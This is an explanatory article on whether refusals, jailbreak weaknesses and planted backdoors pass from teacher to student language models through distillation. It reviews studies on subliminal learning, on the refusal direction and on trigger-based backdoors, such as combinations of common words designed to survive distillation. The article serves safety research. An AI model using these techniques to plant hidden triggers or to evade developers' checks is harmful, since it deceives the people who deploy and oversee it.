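# Whether Safety Failures and Hidden Backdoors Survive Distillation into Smaller Models

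## What distillation copies and how its safety effects are measured

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to make small language models that cost little to run and still behave much like large ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families as examples. Teachers have usually had safety training, which makes them refuse requests for things like malware or instructions to build a weapon. They may also have accidental or planted weaknesses. Distillation could pass on a teacher's refusals, its weaknesses, both or neither, and it could also damage any safety training the student already had.

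*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and started from the idea that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers hold information. A network shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects how the network groups things. A small network, the student, made 146 errors on a test of handwritten digits after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities of a larger network, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single bias value for that digit, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This second result matters more for safety because the student learned to recognise a digit that appeared in none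 of its training examples.

### Text-only, logit and on-policy distillation

Suppose a company runs a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and wants a version with 3 billion that fits on a phone. It collects 50,000 prompts, one of which asks why bread rises. Both models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. After "Bread rises because of", the larger model, called the teacher, might assign 70% to "yeast", 20% to "gas" and 10% to "heat".

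In text-only distillation, the company has the teacher write a full answer to each prompt, then trains the student on those answers as though people had written them. The student's training text contains "yeast" but doesn't show that "gas" came second, unless the teacher answers the same prompt many times. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced the method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the highest-scoring translation their search could find for each, and trained the student on the result. Text-only distillation requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so it works on a commercial model behind a closed interface. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a language model for statistics, used it for those practical reasons.

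In logit distillation the student also receives the 70, 20 and 10, and training pushes its probabilities towards them at every position. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that the text can come from the teacher or from an existing dataset. The company now needs the teacher's scores, which closed providers often withhold, and the two models must usually share a vocabulary so that their probabilities line up token by token. For that reason, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, took each teacher and student from the same model family. Papers use different names for access to the scores. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, call it grey-box and reserve white-box for methods that copy a teacher's internal features,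 whereas Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call it white-box.

Both methods have the defect that the student trains on text somebody else wrote, but in use it must continue from its own words, including its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, such as "Bread rises because of heat in the oven", and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each point in the sentence. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) developed a general version with a setting for the fraction of the training text that the student writes. The company has to keep the teacher running throughout training, because the student writes the text as training proceeds. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, though some variants need only the probability of each token the student chose.

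### The loss function

Much of the research on logit distillation trains the student to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties:

L = (1 − α) × CE + α × KL(p ‖ q)

L is the loss, the number that training minimizes, and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. At each position in the text, p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student, respectively, give token v, based on the prompt and the text so far. CE, the cross-entropy, is −log q(y), where y is the token that actually comes next in the reference text. It is large when the student gives that token a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. It is the sum of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Training averages CE and KL over all positions.

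In the bread example, the student might currently give "yeast" 50%, "gas" 30% and "heat" 20%. If the reference text continues with "yeast", the cross-entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and the divergence from the teacher's 70%, 20% and 10% is about 0.09. With α at 0.5, the loss is 0.39. If the reference text continued with "gas" instead, the cross-entropy would pull the student towards "gas", while the divergence would still pull it towards "yeast".

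The same formula roughly covers the other two forms. It describes text-only distillation when α is 0 and the teacher wrote the reference text, and the basic on-policy method when α is 1 and the student wrote the text. Many on-policy methods also swap p and q inside the divergence, which changes the forward KL above into reverse KL. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for assigning too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalises it for assigning too much to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Hinton and colleagues added a temperature, which divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities and so gives the less likely tokens more weight.

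*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.5, a common choice. This puts half the weight on reference answers from a public dataset that the teacher did not write. A student trained this way may stop refusing because of the dataset, regardless of how the teacher would have responded.

### Refusals, jailbreaks, backdoors and their rates

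A refusal, meaning a reply that declines a harmful request, can be hard to recognise. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student model partway through on-policy distillation was asked for tools that scrape email addresses. It apologised, then offered information about popular tools. The study's classifier labelled the reply harmful, but a count of apologetic phrases would probably have marked it as a refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) relies on such a phrase count and adds a second language model as a judge to correct the figures for its teacher. Evaluations also need to count how often a model declines harmless requests, since a model that declines everything looks perfectly safe on harmful ones.

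A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by adding an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays hidden until a trigger, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic", appears in the input. De Muri and colleagues study triggers that make a model answer harmful requests, while Mansurov and colleagues study triggers that make it refuse ordinary ones.

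The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The trigger success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. Papers use "attack success rate" for either of the first two. Budathoki and colleagues use it for harmful compliance, and De Muri and colleagues use it for trigger success. The false trigger rate shows whether a backdoor is causing the behaviour. A student that answers 60% of harmful requests with the trigger has a backdoor if it answers only 5% without it, but has mostly just stopped refusing if it answers 55% without it.

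Even rates of the same kind can be hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts matters. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a given harmful request, the chance of at least one answer in 392 tries is 98%. A study that counts a request as answered if any of many tries succeeds will therefore report a far higher rate than one that counts a single reply. Judges also make errors, so the expected measured rate includes the harmful answers the judge catches plus the safe answers it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two models both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more harmful answers than it wrongly flags safe ones for the first model, and does the reverse for the second. The same judge may also misread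 a distilled student more often than its teacher, since a small student may write shorter or clumsier replies.

### Three comparisons

A student's failure rate means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare it with the rate of the teacher, the starting model (the student before distillation) or a control student, which goes through the same training with a clean teacher or no teacher. In each invented example below, the distilled student answers 20% of harmful requests.

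| Case | Teacher | Starting model | Control student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 31% | 20% |

In case A, the control student reached 19% without that teacher, so the weakness is newly acquired from the training itself, and the student's exact match with the teacher is close to coincidence. A researcher who compared the student only with the teacher would call the weakness inherited, and one who compared it only with the starting model would report that it had lost refusals it used to give. Case B differs only in the control, and there 14 of the 15 points do come from the teacher. In case C, the student looks much less safe than its teacher, although distillation made it safer than it was before.

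The same ambiguities arise in real experiments. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) measures how often student models refuse harmless requests. Under one prompt format, its Gemma-3 student initially refused 10% of these requests and the teacher refused 32%, so matching the teacher would have raised the student's refusal rate. Under another format, the student started at 19.5% and the teacher was at 12%, so matching the teacher would have lowered it.

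Budathoki and colleagues distilled a small Gemma 2 model on harmless instructions, and its rate of compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16% to 51%. A copy trained on the same instructions without a teacher reached 53%, so there is no sign that the teacher contributed to the increase. Without that control, distillation would have appeared to cause severe damage. On another test, HarmBench, a small Llama 3.2 model's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% with a teacher and to 23% without one, so the teacher's probabilities do seem to have contributed in that case.

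The right control depends on the claim. To show that a planted or altered trait has passed from teacher to student, the natural control is a student of the unaltered teacher. De Muri and colleagues, who found that common backdoors mostly fail to transfer, trained such students and found that about 10% of their replies to harmful requests were harmful, or about 20% when the distillation data was mathematics. A 20% rate in a maths-trained student of a backdoored teacher would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding teacher with a student of the unaltered teacher and with an untrained student. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) measures one of its effects against a control that matches the format of the training data.

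A more radical control removes the teacher's information and keeps everything else. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every option. Students trained this way often showed the largest gains in accuracy. The experiments used image and audio classifiers and very small language models, so the result may not carry over to chat models, but it shows that an improvement after distillation need not have come from the teacher.

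### Distilling a model and shrinking it

Distillation changes what a model learns from, but a student can be as large as its teacher. A model can also be shrunk without distillation by pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network. Kim and Rush applied pruning as a separate step after distillation.

Distilling a model into a smaller one combines copying with compression, so a difference in safety between teacher and student can have several causes. If the company's phone model refuses fewer harmful requests than its 70-billion-parameter teacher, distillation may have failed to pass on the refusals, the smaller network may lack the capacity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have refused less from the start. Using a student the same size as the teacher rules out the capacity explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues built their main experiments this way, with students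 that could in principle reproduce the teacher perfectly. De Muri and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into another of the same size. Mansurov and colleagues gave each teacher one student of equal size and one smaller, which tests both whether a trait transfers at all and whether it also survives compression.

A student the same size as its teacher often starts from the same model, as in the work of Mansurov and colleagues, because that is the easiest way to obtain one. This is a complication because the shared origin may itself help a trait pass from teacher to student. When a company trains an unrelated small model on text from a closed frontier model, the two models share neither size nor origin.

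## Why a teacher's behaviour may or may not reach the student

A behaviour must affect the distillation data to reach the student, even if the teacher and student share an origin. On prompts without the trigger, a backdoored teacher gives nearly the same answers, with nearly the same probabilities, as a clean teacher would, so a student trained on those prompts gets almost no information about the backdoor. A broad trait, such as bluntness or a general readiness to answer harmful requests, tends to shift the teacher's probabilities a little on almost every prompt, so almost any distillation data will contain some evidence of it.

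Mansurov and colleagues use this argument from coverage to explain why gains on a test passed from teacher to student in their experiments but a backdoor did not. They trained a teacher on questions from a science test, ARC-Challenge, then had it write sequences of numbers. A small Qwen3 student trained only on those numbers improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on the test, whereas a student of a clean teacher fell to 47.4%. When the teacher instead had a backdoor that made it refuse ordinary requests, the same small model acquired none of the backdoor from the teacher's number sequences.

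Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, give a way to measure coverage. Their teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. For each reply, they take its log-probability under the trait prompt and subtract its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. The mean of this gap over replies the teacher writes with the trait prompt is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it is never negative and is zero only where the trait doesn't change the replies. The same algebra applies when comparing a backdoored teacher with a clean one, where the gap should be close to zero on any prompt without the trigger.

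### Why probabilities reveal more than text

Suppose a combination of common words triggers a backdoor, and one of those words alone raises the chance that the teacher opens with an unwanted refusal from 0.0001 to 0.001. The company has 5,000 harmless prompts that contain the word. In text-only distillation, with one sampled answer per prompt, about five answers will open with the refusal. In logit distillation, all 5,000 probability targets include the raised chance of a refusal.

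On average, the two methods push the student equally hard. If we treat the opening as a single token, the push on its logit is the target minus the student's current probability. For a student that starts at 0.0001, each probability target pushes up by 0.0009, or 4.5 over all the prompts. In the sampled text, five refusals each push up by almost 1 and the other 4,995 answers each push down by 0.0001, which also totals 4.5. But the sample could easily contain two refusals or eight by chance, and a filter that deletes odd refusals would leave none. The probability targets spread the same push evenly over thousands of prompts, which should help the student learn that the word is what matters.

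*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. The researchers taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill no model could have learned elsewhere. This teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers removed digits and words related to the task. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on this data, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The predictions of a student trained on the same data as plain text explained none of it.

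The same paper also shows a limit to the coverage argument, because a backdoor can transfer through data that never contains its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then had it write number sequences containing neither names nor French. Students trained to match its probabilities on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others. When students trained on sampled text from a teacher built in a different way, transfer took 4.5 million sequences and peaked at 17%. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every input, so a backdoor can slightly disturb the teacher's probabilities even where its trigger is absent. However, the setup favoured transfer because the student started from the same model as the teacher and, for the 23.5% result,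 the researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the altered teacher.

### The shared-starting-point theorem

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, named the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it "subliminal learning". In their best-known example, a teacher with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists develops the same preference. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why this happens when teacher and student start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate the core of the theorem in a few lines in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

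Let θ₀ be the starting weights that the two models share. Some training, for example towards loving owls, moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each of the model's outputs on the distillation inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small move, the teacher's outputs change by approximately

J Δ_T

The student is still at θ₀, so this change is exactly the error it has to correct. If it takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, its weights move by

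Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and it turns errors in the outputs into corrections to the weights. The inner product of the two moves, which multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results, is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite ones. It comes to

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Δ_Tᵀ Jᵀ J Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The last expression is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, whatever inputs the company chose for distillation.

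Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's weights have moved by (3, 1). If the one output used for distillation responds to the weights in the proportions (1, −2), the teacher's output changes by 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves in the direction (1, −2). The student's second weight moves the opposite way to the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's direction and the teacher's movement is still 3 − 2 = 1. If the output responds in the proportions (1, −3), the teacher's output changes by 3 − 3 = 0, so the student doesn't move. The second case illustrates the coverage argument, because the teacher has changed in a way that doesn't affect its output on these inputs.

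If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, for example one that is low for models with a trait such as a preference for owls, then Δ_T points in the direction in which that loss falls fastest. A student that moves at less than a right angle to Δ_T also lowers the loss, if its step is small enough. The result also holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in logit distillation, which puts an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, because that matrix cannot make the product negative. For sampled text, the result holds only on average over the samples.

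### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different Jacobian, and its error includes every difference between the two models as well as the teacher's recent change. The inner product is then no longer a sum of squares and can take either sign. If the models have different numbers of weights, the inner product is undefined. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer in these cases, but it doesn't rule it out.

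The guarantee also covers only one small step of plain gradient descent. Real distillation takes many steps, each from slightly different weights, and usually relies on an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. That rescaling alone can break the guarantee. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student began from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it read digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing gives 10%. On 78% of steps, the direction that improved the student's imitation also improved its digit reading,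 but only slightly, because the directions for the two tasks were almost at right angles. When the researchers removed the small part the directions shared from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before.

Individual examples have similarly weak effects in language models. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between an example's gap and the measured effect of one update on the student. When they grouped examples by gap and trained on each group for 200 steps, the gap's correlation with the student's total movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. The effect therefore builds up over many updates, but the small-step reasoning has a limit when the teacher moves too far from the starting weights. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, students learned more as the teacher moved further from those weights, up to a point, and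 then learned less.

The guarantee also applies only to the teacher's change as a whole, and a particular harmful behaviour may be a part of that change that does not show in the outputs the student learns from. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes while still reading digits correctly. They then trained students from the same starting point to match only the teachers' digit outputs. In a narrow, simple network, the student's rate of confusion was about 41% of the teacher's. In two convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images, it was close to zero.

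### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem doesn't identify which parts of the text carry a trait or what changes inside the student. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) addressed the first gap with divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. To find them, *Imprinting* gives a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding teacher the same text and compares their top predictions at every position. A token counts if the teacher that wrote it also ranks it first and the other teacher ranks something else first. Only about 2% of positions qualify, and many of the tokens there are ordinary words. For example, "how" is a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the other teacher's.

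Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer, according to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), most of the effect remained on the largest dataset when training skipped only the first such token in each example. The signal can also lie in how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones, drawing each number as often as the teacher had used it to start a sequence. This destroyed any pattern in the numbers' order. Training on the random sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

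*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour towards some trait when added to its activations, the values it computes internally as it reads and writes. Blank and colleagues found that telling a teacher "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding such a vector. The instruction makes the teacher speak well of cats and also changes which numbers it generates, in ways specific to that model. A student trained on those numbers can reproduce the changes by learning a similar vector, which also makes it fond of cats.

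Their interventions support this explanation. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the student's shift along the vector it had learned, more than half of its new behaviour disappeared. The explanation also helps predict which traits transfer. In a test of 16 animals, students came to prefer most of the animals whose vectors could make the original model prefer them. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

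A single vector probably doesn't fully explain how a teacher's behaviour reaches the student. Dubiński and colleagues fitted one directly to the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on test inputs like those in the teacher's training. On inputs that fell between the whole numbers the teacher had seen, the vector explained 11% of the variation and the student 29%. The student may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that a teacher told to like emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald, and that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in about 75% of 900 comparisons. A test for one exact behaviour could miss this kind of transfer.

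The training recipe also matters, but the evidence on it conflicts. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. Tang and colleagues obtained it in a small Pythia model without either, after raising the learning rate. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the trait often weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

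### Students from another model family

If Blank and colleagues are right, hidden traits should transfer little between model families, because each model represents concepts with different directions in its activations. To test this, they added OLMo's own vector for a trait to OLMo, which made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that transfer requires shared starting weights, because only a student with the same internal structure can link a pattern of numbers to the teacher's trait.

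The divergence-token account makes a less definite prediction. It locates the signal in the text, which a student from any family can train on. Transfer should then depend on whether the tokens are meaningful in the other model. A slight preference for cautious wording might transfer, but one for the number 417 probably would not.

Experiments with number sequences mostly suggest that traits transfer weakly between model families, rather than not at all. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo models, but only 14% of those students preferred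 the target animal more strongly than every control student did, compared with 97% when a Pythia teacher and student started from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues used word-based answers instead of numbers. In one of their tests, the teacher's skill at counting letters did not transfer to a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, although that student could learn the skill directly.

A preference can pass between different models when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from successive generations of Qwen. Much of the preference was visible in the teacher's probabilities, which were higher for "bear" even when the text never mentioned one. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a small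 Pythia model to a larger one. The theory therefore suggests that a company training an unrelated student on a closed model's text would mainly transfer behaviours that show in the text itself. The student can learn these without shared weights, just as it would from text written by people.

### Why refusals can fade without a bad teacher

A student can lose refusals that it had before distillation even if its teacher is safe and its training data is harmless. If the data contains no harmful requests, the teacher's refusals never appear in it, and nothing in the loss penalises the student for losing its own. Shared starting weights don't protect these refusals, because the theorem concerns what has changed in the teacher since the common starting point, and refusals that both models already had are not part of that change.

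Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal. Every example pairs a request with a helpful answer, so the student becomes more likely to open with an answer and less likely to open with "I'm sorry". How much this affects its responses to harmful requests depends on how it internally distinguishes them from harmless ones.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proposed that chat models' refusals depend on a single direction in their activations. To find it, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made models answer harmful requests they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Training that shifts or weakens this direction could therefore weaken refusals on many subjects at once, even if the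 training data covers none of them.

Later work complicates this description. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to the directions for refusing tasks the model cannot do. *Minionese* (2026), a review of this research, reports evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

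Distillation could damage a model's ability to recognise harm, its tendency to refuse, or both. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, examined a Llama 3 model after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate in its activations, but the activations had shifted strongly along a direction associated with compliance. They conclude that the model still recognised harm and had only become more likely to answer. Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation and found that the refusal direction itself moved away from that of the starting model and separated harmful from harmless requests less well, at least when they trained the student with the markers that chat models use to set off each speaker's turn.

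Both could be right, since information about harm may survive elsewhere in the activations while the part that triggers refusals weakens. If so, retraining the student to refuse harmful requests should take fewer examples than if it also had to relearn how to detect them.

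## Experiments with backdoored teachers

Researchers first proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors. This made sense because a student trained only on clean data is never exposed to the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers with much better results than ordinary fine-tuning or pruning, but Xia, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks still worked afterwards (*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, 2022).

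*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced an attack on image classifiers that is designed to survive distillation. A developer might download a capable but backdoored classifier from a public website and distil it on clean pictures. If the attack works, the small student assigns any picture that carries the trigger to the class the attacker chose.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) rebuilt this attack and, as a control, tested the trigger on networks that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these clean networks assigned 94% to 96% of the pictures with the trigger to the attacker's class. Students of the backdoored teacher did so for 92% to 96%. The trigger was a pattern that fools image classifiers in general, so the students may not have inherited anything. On a harder set with 50 classes, the trigger had almost no effect on clean networks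 but fooled the students 54% to 62% of the time. However, planting that backdoor cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which a developer would probably notice.

Backdoors can nevertheless survive distillation in image classifiers. Wang and Zhao planted a backdoor in a teacher, using a nearly invisible trigger. Clean networks chose the attacker's class for less than 5% of pictures with the trigger, but students distilled on clean CIFAR-10 pictures chose it for 93% to 99%. Even a plain white square, which had almost no effect on clean networks, worked on at least 75% of pictures. Wang and Zhao think their backdoor transfers because it slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, as the coverage argument requires.

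In 2025, *Taught Well Learned Ill* described backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and become active only in the student, so inspecting the teacher would not reveal them. Wang and Zhao suspect that the trigger is again just a pattern that fools most networks, and that the teacher has been trained to ignore it but the student has not. They tested a simplified version of the attack, which fooled students more than half the time only when the trigger also strongly affected a clean network. With a weak trigger, it worked about 2% of the time. The original attack is more elaborate, so this test doesn't settle whether they are right.

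Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers to classify text, for example by labelling product reviews positive or negative. With ordinary triggers, the trigger success rate on product reviews fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. With triggers optimised to survive distillation, it stayed between about 60% and nearly 100% across five tasks and nine students. But the optimised triggers also worked when the teacher had no backdoor, so their success may not be entirely due to backdoor transfer. One trigger was the pair of words "bonus" and "faster", which any classifier of reviews might take as praise. The teacher does seem to have contributed, since success in one student rose from about 50% to 90% as the teacher's influence on training increased.

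### Rare and common trigger words in chat models

In October 2025, De Muri and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive distillation in chat models. They used six backdoored Llama 2 models built by other researchers. Each was meant to answer harmful requests when its trigger appeared, such as the nonsense word "BadMagic", the phrase "Current year: 2024" or the word "SUDO". They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model of the same size, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. They then gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

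Every student answered fewer than 6% of the requests containing the trigger. For five of the six backdoors, this is fairly weak evidence that backdoors don't transfer, because the teachers answered only 10% to 37% of such requests. The sixth is more informative because its teacher answered 93% of requests containing "SUDO", while its student answered 2.0% with the word and 1.3% without it. The triggers were rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions, so the teachers' probabilities contained almost no information about the triggers' effects.

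The researchers then built a backdoor triggered by a combination of words that are each common in such datasets but hardly ever appear together. The teacher therefore behaves normally while generating the distillation data, but each word alone still shifts its probabilities slightly, and logit distillation can pass these shifts to the student. To test this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the words, then restored them in stages. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more instructions, and most of the effect came from instructions with only one of the words.

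In the main experiment, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and the student a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. With the trigger, the teacher answered 99% of harmful requests and the student 24%. Without it, they answered 3% and 2%. A student of a clean teacher, trained on the same instructions, answered about 10%, so a developer who compared the two students without knowing the trigger would have judged the backdoored one safer. It probably refused more often because the data used to plant the backdoor also taught its teacher to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

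The backdoor was much weaker when the attacker guessed the distillation data wrongly. Students of the same teacher answered 7.8% of harmful requests with the trigger after training on real ChatGPT conversations and 8.9% after training on programming tasks, against about 2% without the trigger. The gap suggests that some conditional behaviour transferred. But a clean teacher's students, trained on the same datasets, answered 9% of harmful requests without a trigger, so the attacker gained nothing in practice. When the attacker prepared for all three datasets, the student trained on conversations answered 60% with the trigger and 6% without.

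The strength of transfer also depends on how the developer trains the student. When De Muri and colleagues raised the learning rate to 2.5 times its usual value, the rate with the trigger rose from 24% to 60%, while the rate without it rose only from 2% to 5%. The student also lost some general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 60% to 51%, so a careful developer might avoid that setting.

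### Separating transfer from lost refusals

Distillation can weaken refusals even without a backdoor, so a high trigger success rate for a jailbreak is hard to interpret without the false trigger rate. De Muri and colleagues repeated their experiment with three more pairs of models, first with the jailbreak backdoor and then with one that makes the model answer in French. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

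| Teacher and student | Teacher, jailbreak | Student, jailbreak | Student, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4% / 4.3% | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3% / 3.1% | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1% / 4.0% | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

Comparing the two figures in each cell, the evidence that the jailbreak backdoor transferred is clearest for Llama 2, where the trigger raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 25%. The Qwen student had the highest rate with the trigger, 63%, but it answered 45% of harmful requests without it. The Mistral student answered 21% with or without the trigger, so its rate reflects weak refusals and not the backdoor.

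It is unclear why the Qwen and Mistral students refused so little. Training on harmless instructions or learning from a backdoored teacher may have weakened their refusals, or the students may have refused less from the start. A comparison with students of a clean teacher would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers report one only for their Llama 3 models.

The French backdoor avoids the problem, because losing its refusals doesn't make a student answer English questions in French. All three students answered in French on about half or more of the triggered prompts and on less than 4% of the others. The backdoor transferred between Llama 2 and Mistral at least as well as between two Llama 2 models, even though Llama 2 and Mistral come from different companies and don't share starting weights. Subliminal learning from number sequences is much weaker between model families.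 Here, however, the student's prompts contain the individual trigger words, and the teacher's probabilities on those prompts shift towards French in a way that a model from any family can learn.

### The same backdoor through text and through probabilities

All of those experiments used the teacher's probabilities. In 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared text-only and logit distillation, using a backdoor that makes the teacher refuse ordinary instructions. As with the French backdoor, a student that had only become less likely to refuse would not appear to have inherited it. The teachers were a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. After training on about 1,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, they refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts.

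Each teacher had one student of its own size and one smaller student. The students learned either from number sequences or from answers to 3,000 everyday questions in Dolly, a public dataset. They trained either on the teacher's text alone or on its probabilities as well. Both methods used the same prompts, so they were meant to differ only in the training signal. The table shows how often each student refused prompts containing a trigger of three common words. The last column gives the refusal rate without the trigger for the students in the column before it.

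| Student | Before distillation | Text-only, everyday questions | Logit, number sequences | Logit, everyday questions | Same student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
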